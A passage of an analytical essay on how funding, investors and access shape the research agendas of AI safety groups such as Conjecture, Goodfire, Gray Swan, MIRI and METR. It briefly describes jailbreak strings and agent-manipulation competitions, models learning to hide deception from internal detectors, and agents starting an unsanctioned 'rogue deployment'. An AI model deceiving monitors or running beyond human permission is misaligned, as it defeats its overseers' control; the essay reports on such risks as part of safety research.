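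The effects of hospital privatization can be measured in deaths. In a revised version of their study, Duggan and colleagues estimate that the 258 privatizations led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million annually, or roughly $750,000 for each additional death. Voters and politicians can judge that figure, but nobody can make a similar calculation for a safety group that gives up deception research to sell a privacy tool.

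Researchers could still test part of the claim about legal form. They could list AI safety problems, ask customers which ones they would pay to have solved and ask experts which matter most, then track which problems companies and nonprofits choose over the following years. This could show whether companies choose more saleable work than nonprofits do, although the experts would probably disagree about which problems matter most.

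There are also far fewer AI safety groups than hospitals. Horwitz's seven-point gap in psychiatric emergency care is clear across many hundreds of hospitals, but among 20 nonprofits and 20 companies it would be a difference of one or two organizations. Nonprofit hospitals also earn much of their income by treating patients, so they resemble a nonprofit that sells model evaluations more than one that is funded by grants.

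Horwitz decided against basing the hospital study on hospitals that changed form, because hospitals that were losing money were more likely to change form and also more likely to cut investment in their services. An AI safety nonprofit that becomes a company after losing its main grant presents the same problem, since it might have had to change its research even if it had stayed a nonprofit.

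## Histories of AI safety startups

Groups that were companies from the start avoid one problem in the hospital studies, because a change of legal form can't explain a change in their work. But their founders wrote much of what outsiders know about them, often while raising money or explaining a failure. The date of a founder's statement therefore matters as much as its content, since doubts about a method are easier to believe if the founder expressed them before money ran short.

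### Conjecture's plan to pay for research

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a community that built large language models and released them publicly. Conjecture (2022) announced three initial lines of research:

- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, using methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters
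- a view of language models as simulators that can play many characters, instead of as agents with goals of their own
- the history and philosophy of alignment research, partly to recover ideas that others had dropped too soon

None of this had an obvious customer, but the founders expected products to support it. They argued that a for-profit company could raise money quickly, and that appealing to many investors would let them choose those who supported the mission. Their first backers included Stripe's founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX also financed a large charitable fund.

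Conjecture had not decided what to sell when it published its announcement, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. A note to the forum version mentioned access to models, interpretability tools and subscription software as possibilities. The team thought they could spend a significant amount of time on research first, and that they could make a profit without building more powerful models than anyone else had.

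Conjecture's founders also kept complete control of the company, so shareholders who wanted more revenue couldn't change the research agenda by replacing them. Any financial pressure could affect the agenda only through the founders' own decisions about how to keep the company going.

### Months spent on legibility

The first pressure on Conjecture's research came from funders. In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), the company wrote that it had first approached the established funders of alignment research, and that fundraising took much more of its senior staff's time than expected. It also wrote that for several months it put too much effort into making its work "legible to funders," meaning easy for them to judge, which slowed its research.

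Conjecture spent longer polishing its work, partly to attract funders. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, in which effort goes into what a funder can see. It isn't agenda drift, because the company kept the same topics. Conjecture admitted that it had also wanted to avoid embarrassing itself, and that it had overestimated how much polish would help with fundraising.

Conjecture judged its early results harshly. In its main interpretability paper, it had proposed that the basic units of a neural network are geometric regions called polytopes rather than individual neurons. The company called the idea's practical value "negligible." The essay on simulators was popular, but experienced researchers hadn't found it helpful. An incubator for independent researchers had failed to produce radically different ideas, and Conjecture didn't plan to run it again.

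Conjecture also wrote that it should have started building products earlier and focused more on venture capital. It was setting up a product arm, Lemma Labs, which would use the same computing infrastructure as the researchers "without taking resources away from our research agenda." FTX had collapsed earlier that month, but Conjecture said alignment funding had been too scarce for its plans even before then.

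### Products and cognitive emulation

In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in June 2023, two anonymous critics put Conjecture's 2022 funding at roughly $10 million. According to them, Conjecture then tried to raise another round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety work, to become an alignment research organization. The round largely failed, and Conjecture turned to ordinary venture capital. The critics estimated that about a third of its staff of at least 22 were working on products. It had already released one, a transcription service called Verbalize.

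Conjecture replied that the critique contained inaccuracies and dealt with outdated strategies. It said most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who could recommend the fund's grants. The critics answered that more than 90% came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, but its reply didn't address the account of the failed round.

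A rough calculation suggests the pressure could have been strong. If 22 people cost $200,000 each, the payroll is $4.4 million a year, and $10 million lasts a little over two years even without spending on computing. Seven product staff would each have to bring in almost $630,000 a year to cover that payroll. Verbalize would have had to do very well against several established competitors to earn that much.

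In February 2023, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* introduced a new main research direction, which was to build AI systems that work through tasks in human-like steps. Engineers break a task into simple building blocks, combine language models with ordinary software so that each block works reliably, and then assemble the blocks to handle longer tasks. Because people can check each part, they should be able to tell in advance what the system can and can't do. Conjecture presented this as a "far simpler" goal than building a highly capable AI that shares human values.

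A year later, cognitive emulation was also Conjecture's product strategy. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) wrote that the company was "all in" on it after many months of dead ends, and called it "the AI businesses actually want to buy." Companies wanted a system that carried out instructions exactly, and Conjecture was already working with its first enterprise customers.

Conjecture lost some of its researchers over the change. According to the 2023 critique, many of the interpretability researchers left after the company announced the new direction, including Lee Sharkey, who had led some of its best-known interpretability work. Two other researchers, who had written the simulators essay together, had already left in late 2022, before the announcement.

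By December 2024 Conjecture's emphasis had shifted again. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) argued for treating AI as software that engineers can test and maintain. Its five phases began with basic infrastructure and ended with cognitive emulation. That month Conjecture also published tutorials on making simple games with Tactics, its tool for developers. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end. Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

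### Did Conjecture learn or drift?

The order of events gives some help.

| Date | Money | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Venture investors back the company | Interpretability, simulators, philosophy of alignment |
| Late summer 2022 | Talks with the FTX Future Fund | First ideas for cognitive emulation |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses; Conjecture is building a product team | Conjecture judges its early research a disappointment |
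| February 2023 | Verbalize comes out in early 2023 | Cognitive emulation becomes the main direction |
| February 2024 | First enterprise customers | Conjecture concentrates entirely on cognitive emulation |
| December 2024 | Conjecture promotes Tactics to developers | Cognitive emulation becomes the last of five phases |

Conjecture seems to have started work on cognitive emulation before it had a product team, which suggests that it changed its research agenda because of what it learned. Its November 2022 retrospective also supports this explanation, since criticizing its own work could only have made fundraising harder. In the comments on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, one researcher who defended Conjecture said the team was deliberately searching for an agenda, trying a new idea every two weeks or so and dropping those that didn't look promising enough.

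Leahy dated the first ideas to late summer 2022, but he did so in 2024, when the company was already selling the result. Conjecture was also looking for money in the summer of 2022. Other researchers didn't give up on interpretability. In December 2022, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture published early results on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the overlapping concepts that a network's neurons represent. Anthropic published influential work using the same method in October 2023, and many groups took it up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the method a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results, so Conjecture's doubts may have been reasonable. Still, a company with more money might have given its researchers another year.

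Conjecture's first change probably had more than one cause. Its reasons to doubt its early research would explain why it looked for something new, but not why it chose something that businesses wanted to buy. Leahy thought it unsurprising that a good solution to AI's unreliability was also what businesses were looking for, and Conjecture's *Our Story* similarly describes the approach as a good match for what enterprises were asking for. If that is right, Conjecture was in the favorable position of having customers pay for its most important research. Internal memos from 2022 comparing cognitive emulation with ideas that were harder to sell would help to show whether this was true.

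Drift better explains the later move toward developer tools. Tutorials on simple games are only distantly related to the problem of controlling very powerful AI, although Leahy and Alfour could argue that the infrastructure had to come first, and a tool that makes AI programs easier to inspect might contribute to safety. Records of how staff divided their time in 2024 and how much Tactics earned would show whether the tool was supporting the research or had replaced it.

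The clearest case of learning in Conjecture's history ran against its financial interest. The company at first doubted that working with other organizations and policymakers could achieve much, but by November 2022 it had changed its mind, citing the willingness of other alignment groups to cooperate. Leahy went on to spend a good deal of time on policy, which no customer was paying for, and eventually joined a nonprofit to work on it.

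Conjecture doubted that investors determine what AI companies do. In its reply to the critics, it argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because the market demanded it. The same reasoning would imply that Conjecture's founders chose its changes of direction, though they had employees to pay at the time.

### Coordinal and the pull toward security

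Coordinal Research tried to build a platform that would automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask it to repeat a published experiment with some variation, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of the steps it had taken. Coordinal's founder expected AI to speed up all kinds of research and wanted safety research to benefit early.

The project grew out of the Catalyze Impact incubator in the winter of 2024/25. The founder and a partner spent much of the next six months applying for grants, without success. In April 2025, a funder who had turned them down agreed to invest $125,000 in return for shares at a later date. The two had been unsure whether to become a nonprofit or a company, and chose a company partly because they thought investors could finance faster growth and partly because grantmakers were slow to reply.

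More than half of the money went to computing and contractors, and the rest could have paid two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for six months at most.

That September, Coordinal joined a startup accelerator and began work on a different product, a tool for overseeing AI agents. The founder concluded that the safety startups in the program would have to give up much of their safety vision to attract substantial venture funding, because most of the safety work that investors wanted was security software that sits between an AI model and its users. Without that funding, the startups would need grants until they had a product that customers wanted.

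The partners separated in October, and the founder went back to the original plan. If Coordinal drifted, it did so for only a month or two, which is too short to count as a lasting change.

Others continued to raise money for the kind of product Coordinal had dropped. A year later, the New York startup Asymptote Labs raised $5.5 million, 44 times what Coordinal received, for tools that record and block risky actions by AI coding agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*). One funding round can't confirm the founder's view of the market, but it shows that funding was available for such products. This software may also be important, since blocking dangerous actions by AI agents is a goal of control research.

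In early 2026 the founder made a last attempt to win a grant. One part was a set of tests on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven AI research engineering tasks, scored so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Coordinal's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 over a month, at a cost of about $30,000 in computing. The other part was an app for researchers, but a friend who tried it couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient Giving was interested in automated replication of research and asked for a budget. The founder proposed $1 million for a year, a quarter of it for computing. Coefficient declined in April, saying the founder didn't have enough research experience. By then the founder was exhausted and had already decided not to continue without funding.

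Selection fits this history best. Coordinal closed with roughly the agenda it started with, so the field lost a project without anyone changing topic. A survey of surviving safety startups would include Asymptote but not Coordinal. But grant funding seems to have depended on the founder's experience rather than the topic, since Coefficient had shown interest in the subject.

Coordinal also learned that AI companies were adding similar features to their own tools, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, faster than the startup could build them. If large companies would soon provide most of the platform anyway, less would be lost by closing it. The founder had also changed partners twice, taken on too many jobs and shown the work to too few people, and any of these might have caused a company with an ordinary product to fail.

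Conjecture wished it had spent less time making its work legible to funders, while Coordinal's founder wished the benchmark results had been ready six to ten months earlier and regretted refusing to estimate how much the project would reduce the risk from AI. These regrets suggest that a group can harm itself by showing funders either too much or too little.

Only the founder's account supports the claim that investors push safety startups toward security. A better test would compare the plans of everyone who entered the accelerator, including those who failed to raise money, with what each company was building a year later.

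### Goodfire and interpretability as a product

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco, began in 2024 with a focus on interpretability, which Conjecture had stopped pursuing. Its founders included Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. That August, the company raised $7 million to build tools that would let developers see why a model had made a mistake and correct it, so unlike Conjecture, it had a customer in mind from the beginning.

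Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The 2026 round was about 15 times what Conjecture raised in 2022, and more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its grantees in 2025. Goodfire planned to use some of the money for frontier research, according to the press release reproduced in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026).

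Goodfire's main product in 2026 is Silico, a platform for understanding and changing AI models. The company's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them. Customers can use Silico to check, for example, whether a model's predictions rest on a real understanding of biology.

Some of the results that Goodfire advertises have little to do with catastrophic risk. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire reports that giving a model information about its own internal activity led it to propose about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties. Goodfire also reports that another method cost about a ninetieth as much per intervention as using a second language model as a judge.

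Goodfire also continues to publish basic research. Its 2026 titles include *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, on the sparse autoencoders that Sharkey's team had worked on at Conjecture, and a post on recording the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model. Engineers can use recording infrastructure of that kind for both customers and researchers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, product work may then complement research instead of displacing it.

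Goodfire's emphasis has changed from finding and fixing errors in finished models to guiding how models develop during training. The company calls this "intentional design" and featured it prominently in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026), its announcement of the $150 million funding round. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, co-founder Eric Ho had already talked about designing neural networks instead of growing them from data. He also predicted that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028.

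Safety researchers disagree about whether to train models against detectors that examine their internals. If engineers train a model until a detector no longer finds signs of deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses, leaving the engineers without a warning. Supporters reply that understanding a model is of limited use if people may not act on what they learn, and that engineers can keep some detectors out of training as a check.

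This disagreement makes Goodfire hard to classify. A company that sells better models has a financial reason to favor using interpretability in training, but a researcher might also favor it because they believe it will make AI safer. Goodfire shows little sign of drift in its core subject. Selection by investors is a better explanation, because they backed a version of interpretability that customers would pay for, and so much money has probably shifted the field toward that version.

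To detect drift within interpretability research, someone would need to know how Goodfire divides its staff and computing power between customers' problems and dangers such as deception, and whether that division changed after each funding round. It would also help to know which safety projects the company considered and turned down.

After leaving Conjecture, Sharkey helped found Apollo Research and later joined Goodfire, and continued to work on interpretability at both. Conjecture's change of agenda moved this line of research to other organizations. A history of one company can therefore overstate what the field loses when the company changes direction.

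### Gray Swan and a saleable research subject

Gray Swan came out of a lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, both professors there, founded it in 2024 with Andy Zou, then a doctoral student. In 2023, they and their colleagues had shown how to automatically find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Strings found using openly available models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT, whose internals the researchers couldn't see.

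The company's first products followed directly from this work. They included Cygnet, a language model the team had trained to resist such attacks, and Shade, a service that tested customers' models for weaknesses. Gray Swan later added a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, and public competitions with prizes for breaking AI systems.

These competitions have also produced research. In a 2025 competition, whose partners included the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, and the organizers turned the best attacks into a benchmark. A university lab would have struggled to pay for a competition that large, so commercial work seems to have increased research on the founders' original problem.

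The company's research agenda shows little sign of drift. The founders studied attacks on AI models before they had a company, and then sold protection against them. This work was unusually easy to sell because a business that puts a chatbot on its website can easily see why the chatbot shouldn't obey malicious users. It is also easy to measure, since an attack either works or doesn't. Selection again seems the best explanation, because of the many researchers at Carnegie Mellon, the ones who founded a safety company were those whose work already resembled a product.

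Kolter and Fredrikson could also keep their university positions, where they can pursue ideas that Gray Swan's customers won't pay for. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured work and hard-to-measure work in separate jobs. But the two jobs might influence each other. If research on attacking chatbots pays well, the professors may steer their students toward it.

Researchers could test this with the method Azoulay and colleagues used for patents, comparing how the topics of the professors' papers changed after 2024 with how they changed for similar academics who didn't start companies. Gray Swan's contracts would also be informative, because some of its partners are the AI developers whose models it tests, and a developer may care more about attacks that embarrass it in public than about a model that pursues its own goals.

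### Safe Superintelligence and money without a product

A company with enough capital can postpone commercial pressure on its research agenda. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had also invested in Conjecture, and Daniel Levy. They said safe superintelligence would be their first and only product, and that this plan would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave them $1 billion within three months and another $2 billion in the spring of 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

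With $3 billion, Safe Superintelligence can operate for years without a customer, so it doesn't need a commercial product like Conjecture's Verbalize. That sum would pay a staff of 22, the size of Conjecture's, $200,000 a year each for nearly 700 years. Safe Superintelligence's real costs are much higher because it needs enormous computing power to train models.

Capital doesn't remove all outside pressure. In 2025 Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired Gross instead. Investors who bought in at a $32 billion valuation also expect to make money eventually, and a founder who has promised them only one product may be increasingly tempted to release it early.

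So far, Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case of selection, since few founders without Sutskever's reputation could raise billions of dollars on a research plan alone. Outsiders would find it hard to detect drift because the company has published so little about its methods. The most visible sign would be an early product, but it would be ambiguous evidence. In November 2025 Sutskever said that the company might release something sooner than planned, partly because the public and other researchers might need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. If the company does so while it still has billions of dollars, learning will be a more plausible explanation than it would be for a company about to run out of money.

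## Histories of grant-funded nonprofits and university labs

Grant-funded groups sell little, so customer demand can explain little of what they study. They still depend on donors for money, and some also depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models or on a university for permission to hire.

### A market with one dominant funder

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding up the squares:

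*H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. For AI safety grants in 2025, *H* is about 0.54, so the market was slightly more concentrated than one with two equal funders, even though the list includes eight that gave money that year.

Coefficient's staff acknowledged the problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) and asked other donors to correct Coefficient's blind spots. As an example, they said Coefficient had been slow to act on its belief that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was still catching up in 2025. If the field had been funded equally by ten donors, one donor's delay would have held back a tenth of the money.

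Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, to half its budget, then $100,000 from another donor lets it accept $100,000 more from Good Ventures. Losing $100,000 from another donor can therefore cost the group $200,000. This gives smaller donors more influence over such a group than their share of the field's money suggests.

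New groups have a different problem, because a large funder may never look at them. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had so few staff that it could easily miss organizations needing less than $250,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than $19 million that year, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, but funding gaps remained. In 2025 it recommended grants to 89 organizations, with 86% of the money going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The average was about $380,000 per organization, enough for two or three researchers.

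### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened the Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year. By September it had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments.

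Groups that had already received FTX grants couldn't count on keeping them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group in Berkeley, decided to return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later tried to recover money from other recipients.

FTX's collapse, like the federal cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research. But comparing groups that lost FTX grants with similar groups that never had one would understate the collapse's effect on agenda drift, because it hurt both. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the program that covered AI safety while it reconsidered its standards, and a fall in Meta's share price had already shrunk its main donors' fortune. Groups that had never received FTX money also had to compete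 with former FTX grantees for the remaining funding.

The newest groups probably suffered most when the Future Fund shut down. The fund had let more than 100 outside advisers recommend grants, which helped it find people whom established funders didn't know. Those people then had to start again with the established funders. If they gave up, their exit would count as selection rather than agenda drift.

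### Calls for proposals

Grantmakers can also steer research by announcing which topics they will pay for. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025 on research areas it had chosen with its technical advisers. Granted AI's *Technical AI Safety Request for Proposals (RFP)* counts 21 areas, including attacks on models and the "psychology" of language models, so the average would be about $1.9 million per area.

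The call initially asked for only a 300-word statement of interest, so applicants could try a new topic with little effort. It also welcomed people who had barely thought about these topics and offered seed money for new organizations. Myers found that scientists mostly answer calls close to their earlier work, but much of the response to this call could come from newcomers with no earlier safety agenda to give up. Coefficient can still reject a proposal on a listed topic, as it did with Coordinal for lack of research experience.

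The lists are meant to favor important work, at least in principle. MATS, a research training program, places some trainees with the funder's technical team. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, these trainees assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, interview outside experts and pitch neglected work to potential grantees. They may also draft part of a future call after a long literature review. One of their mentors, Jake Mendel, used to be a researcher at the evaluation group Apollo Research.

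Coefficient consults researchers closely, so they influence each other. A group whose work matches a new call may have changed its agenda to win the money, or may have persuaded Coefficient to include its topic. Distinguishing the two would require the dates of the group's earlier plans.

Funders can also cut back on a topic after inviting proposals on it. In February 2026 Coefficient closed a call for proposals on AI tools that help people forecast and reason. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals it had already received than it had planned (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). Such a change can be harder for a five-person group that has just hired someone for the topic than for the foundation.

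Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offers two tiers of funding, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. HHMI scientists needed four or five years before their output pulled ahead, so even the longest of these grants may end too early for the most exploratory work. In a joint call partly funded by Google.org, Google's charitable arm, recipients of Google.org money must release their code under an open license within three months of writing it, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*. Applicants who object can still receive money from the other funders. The condition would make it harder for a group to turn its research into a product that only it can sell, though it doesn't favor any research topic.

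### More donors in 2026

Manifund's estimates for 2026 are much higher than its figures for 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Focus within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Broad; staff find most projects themselves |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Designs giving strategies for wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
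| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Existential risk, including restrictions on AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |

With the smaller funders included, the expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. Coefficient's share falls to 56% even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined giving rises from about $150 million to about $780 million. By the measure above, the market becomes as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal funders, up from 1.9.

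These numbers are rough. Manifund estimated Longview's figure by doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year. New funders may also rely on familiar donors. Lightcone Commons, which plans to give $20 million in 2026, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, so the number of independent sources of money is growing more slowly than the number of funders.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the team responsible for the foundation's AI safety grants. A nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies has to decide whether the foundation counts as one. If many groups refuse its money, the grants will go disproportionately to groups that don't evaluate OpenAI, even if the foundation never tries to avoid criticism.

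Resource dependence theory predicts that groups with several possible funders will follow their own judgment more. The growth in funding since 2025 offers a chance to test this. A group that moved to fashionable or saleable topics because grants were scarce should now be able to return to its old ones. If it doesn't, either its leaders prefer the new work or its staff no longer have the skills for the old work.

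### MIRI turns from mathematics to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is one of the oldest AI safety organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name. For much of the 2010s, its researchers worked on mathematical questions about idealized reasoners. In 2016, for example, they published a method for a reasoner to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet proved or disproved. No company would have paid for this work, and few universities employed anyone to do it.

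MIRI has changed its main focus twice since then. Between 2017 and 2020 it moved to what MIRI (2024) calls "engineering-heavy" alignment research, much of which it kept private. In late 2020 its leaders announced that this work had largely failed to meet their hopes. They considered alternatives for several years, then made policy and public communication the top priority in 2024.

According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the organization changed its aim because it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the new aim was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president,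 Nate Soares, published a book making that case to the general public.

Revenue pressure is a poor explanation for this change. MIRI had no customers, and in 2021 an anonymous donor had given it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, enough for more than two years of spending. At the end of 2024 it still had reserves for about two more years, though it was uncertain about funding after that, according to an automatic summary attached to MIRI's end-of-year update (2024). Its legal form doesn't explain the change either, since it favored staying with research. When Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that its status as a 501(c)(3) charity limited its work in Washington.

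The order of events fits learning better. MIRI acknowledged the failure of its engineering research more than three years before it changed strategy, and Yudkowsky was publicly despairing about alignment by April 2022, several months before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In the terms used for Tern, MIRI left its old problem because the research had failed, and it chose a political campaign because the sudden public interest gave it reason to think one could succeed.

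There are two other possible explanations for the new strategy. It may have suited Tallinn, an important donor who has long supported MIRI and wants restrictions on AI. MIRI may also have had little chance of competing in technical research once companies with vast computing power took up alignment. A memo from 2022 or 2023 comparing donors' likely reactions to each option would help test the first explanation.

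An organization can learn from events and still draw the wrong conclusion. Thousands of researchers saw the same progress in AI that MIRI did, and most of those working on alignment continued that work. They disagree with MIRI partly about whether more research or a political campaign is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody has data that could settle the question.

MIRI still does some alignment research, though much less than before, and it created a team to study technical questions in governance, such as how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Several of its mathematicians left in 2024 to continue their work independently. As with interpretability at Conjecture, the research continued after the organization became less committed to it, but the researchers had to find new support. Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, also changed its main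 research direction more than once in its first few years, although it had no product to sell.

### METR refuses payment but needs access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It began inside ARC, which Paul Christiano founded. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes and started exploratory work on testing advanced models independently, according to a METR post quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. METR's *Updates* dates the organization's final separation from ARC to December 2023.

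The separation let ARC add a line of research without giving up its original one. If ARC had remained a single small organization, evaluations might have displaced alignment theory, because they are much easier to explain to funders and journalists. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in different jobs can also apply to whole organizations.

METR doesn't accept compensation for evaluating models (METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*), and its rules on donations have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes described an earlier policy of accepting gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR now doesn't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction (METR's *Why donate?*).

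METR has raised enough money to keep these rules. In 2024 it received about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative linked to the TED conferences (PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*). In its *November 2025 Progress Report*, METR estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to METR's own account of its funding, its donors now include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it receives some income from a small contract with the European AI Office.

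Donors can't give METR access to a model that a company hasn't released. METR also uses many free tokens, the units of text that companies charge customers to process. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR's access to AI companies' models has been intermittent. Its team examined GPT-4 and Claude before release in early 2023. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that METR seemed to have had no special access since then, though many people in the field believed otherwise. METR's own list has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that its top priority was developing the science of evaluation, and that the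 amount of outside evaluation it did would depend partly on companies' willingness to work with it.

METR can do some of its research without AI companies' permission. It found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, and it ran an experiment showing that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. This work also gives METR some bargaining power, because a company that wants the public to trust its safety claims gains more from a well-known evaluator.

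### How access affects what METR writes

The conditions for METR's access to AI companies' models have improved. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI's lawyers review the report. The evaluation covered only risks from autonomous AI, not alignment or misuse (Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for a joint assessment. The companies could withhold confidential facts but had no right to approve the final publication.

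METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. In a footnote, METR also described how its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the work:

- Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information.
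- METR rarely objected to redactions and mentioned them only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stood by its conclusions and called the project a step toward better assessments. Its openness about these compromises makes the rest of the report easier to trust, but METR still had a reason to avoid the important question of which company has the weakest safeguards. METR itself acknowledged the influence, which makes this some of the most direct evidence that dependence on access affects what a nonprofit publishes. Because companies could leave silently, readers also can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

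A simple calculation shows why donations don't remove the pressure. Let *g* be the value METR's staff place on publishing an unflattering claim, *V* the value of continued access to the company, and *p* the extra chance of losing access if they publish. They should publish if

*g > pV*

Suppose publishing a claim is worth 5 to METR and keeping its access to a company is worth 100. If publishing raises the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 10, so METR leaves the claim out. If a law or a binding contract reduces the added risk to 2 points, the expected loss falls to 2 and METR publishes. A larger budget doesn't reduce this risk, and it could make access more valuable to METR, because more employees would have nothing to work on if the company shut them out.

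In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the authority to require certain redactions. The next month it used that authority to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

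The arrangement hasn't stopped METR from disagreeing with its host. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. One mild disagreement doesn't show how METR would handle a damaging finding, but an evaluator that had given up its independence would probably have avoided even a mild one.

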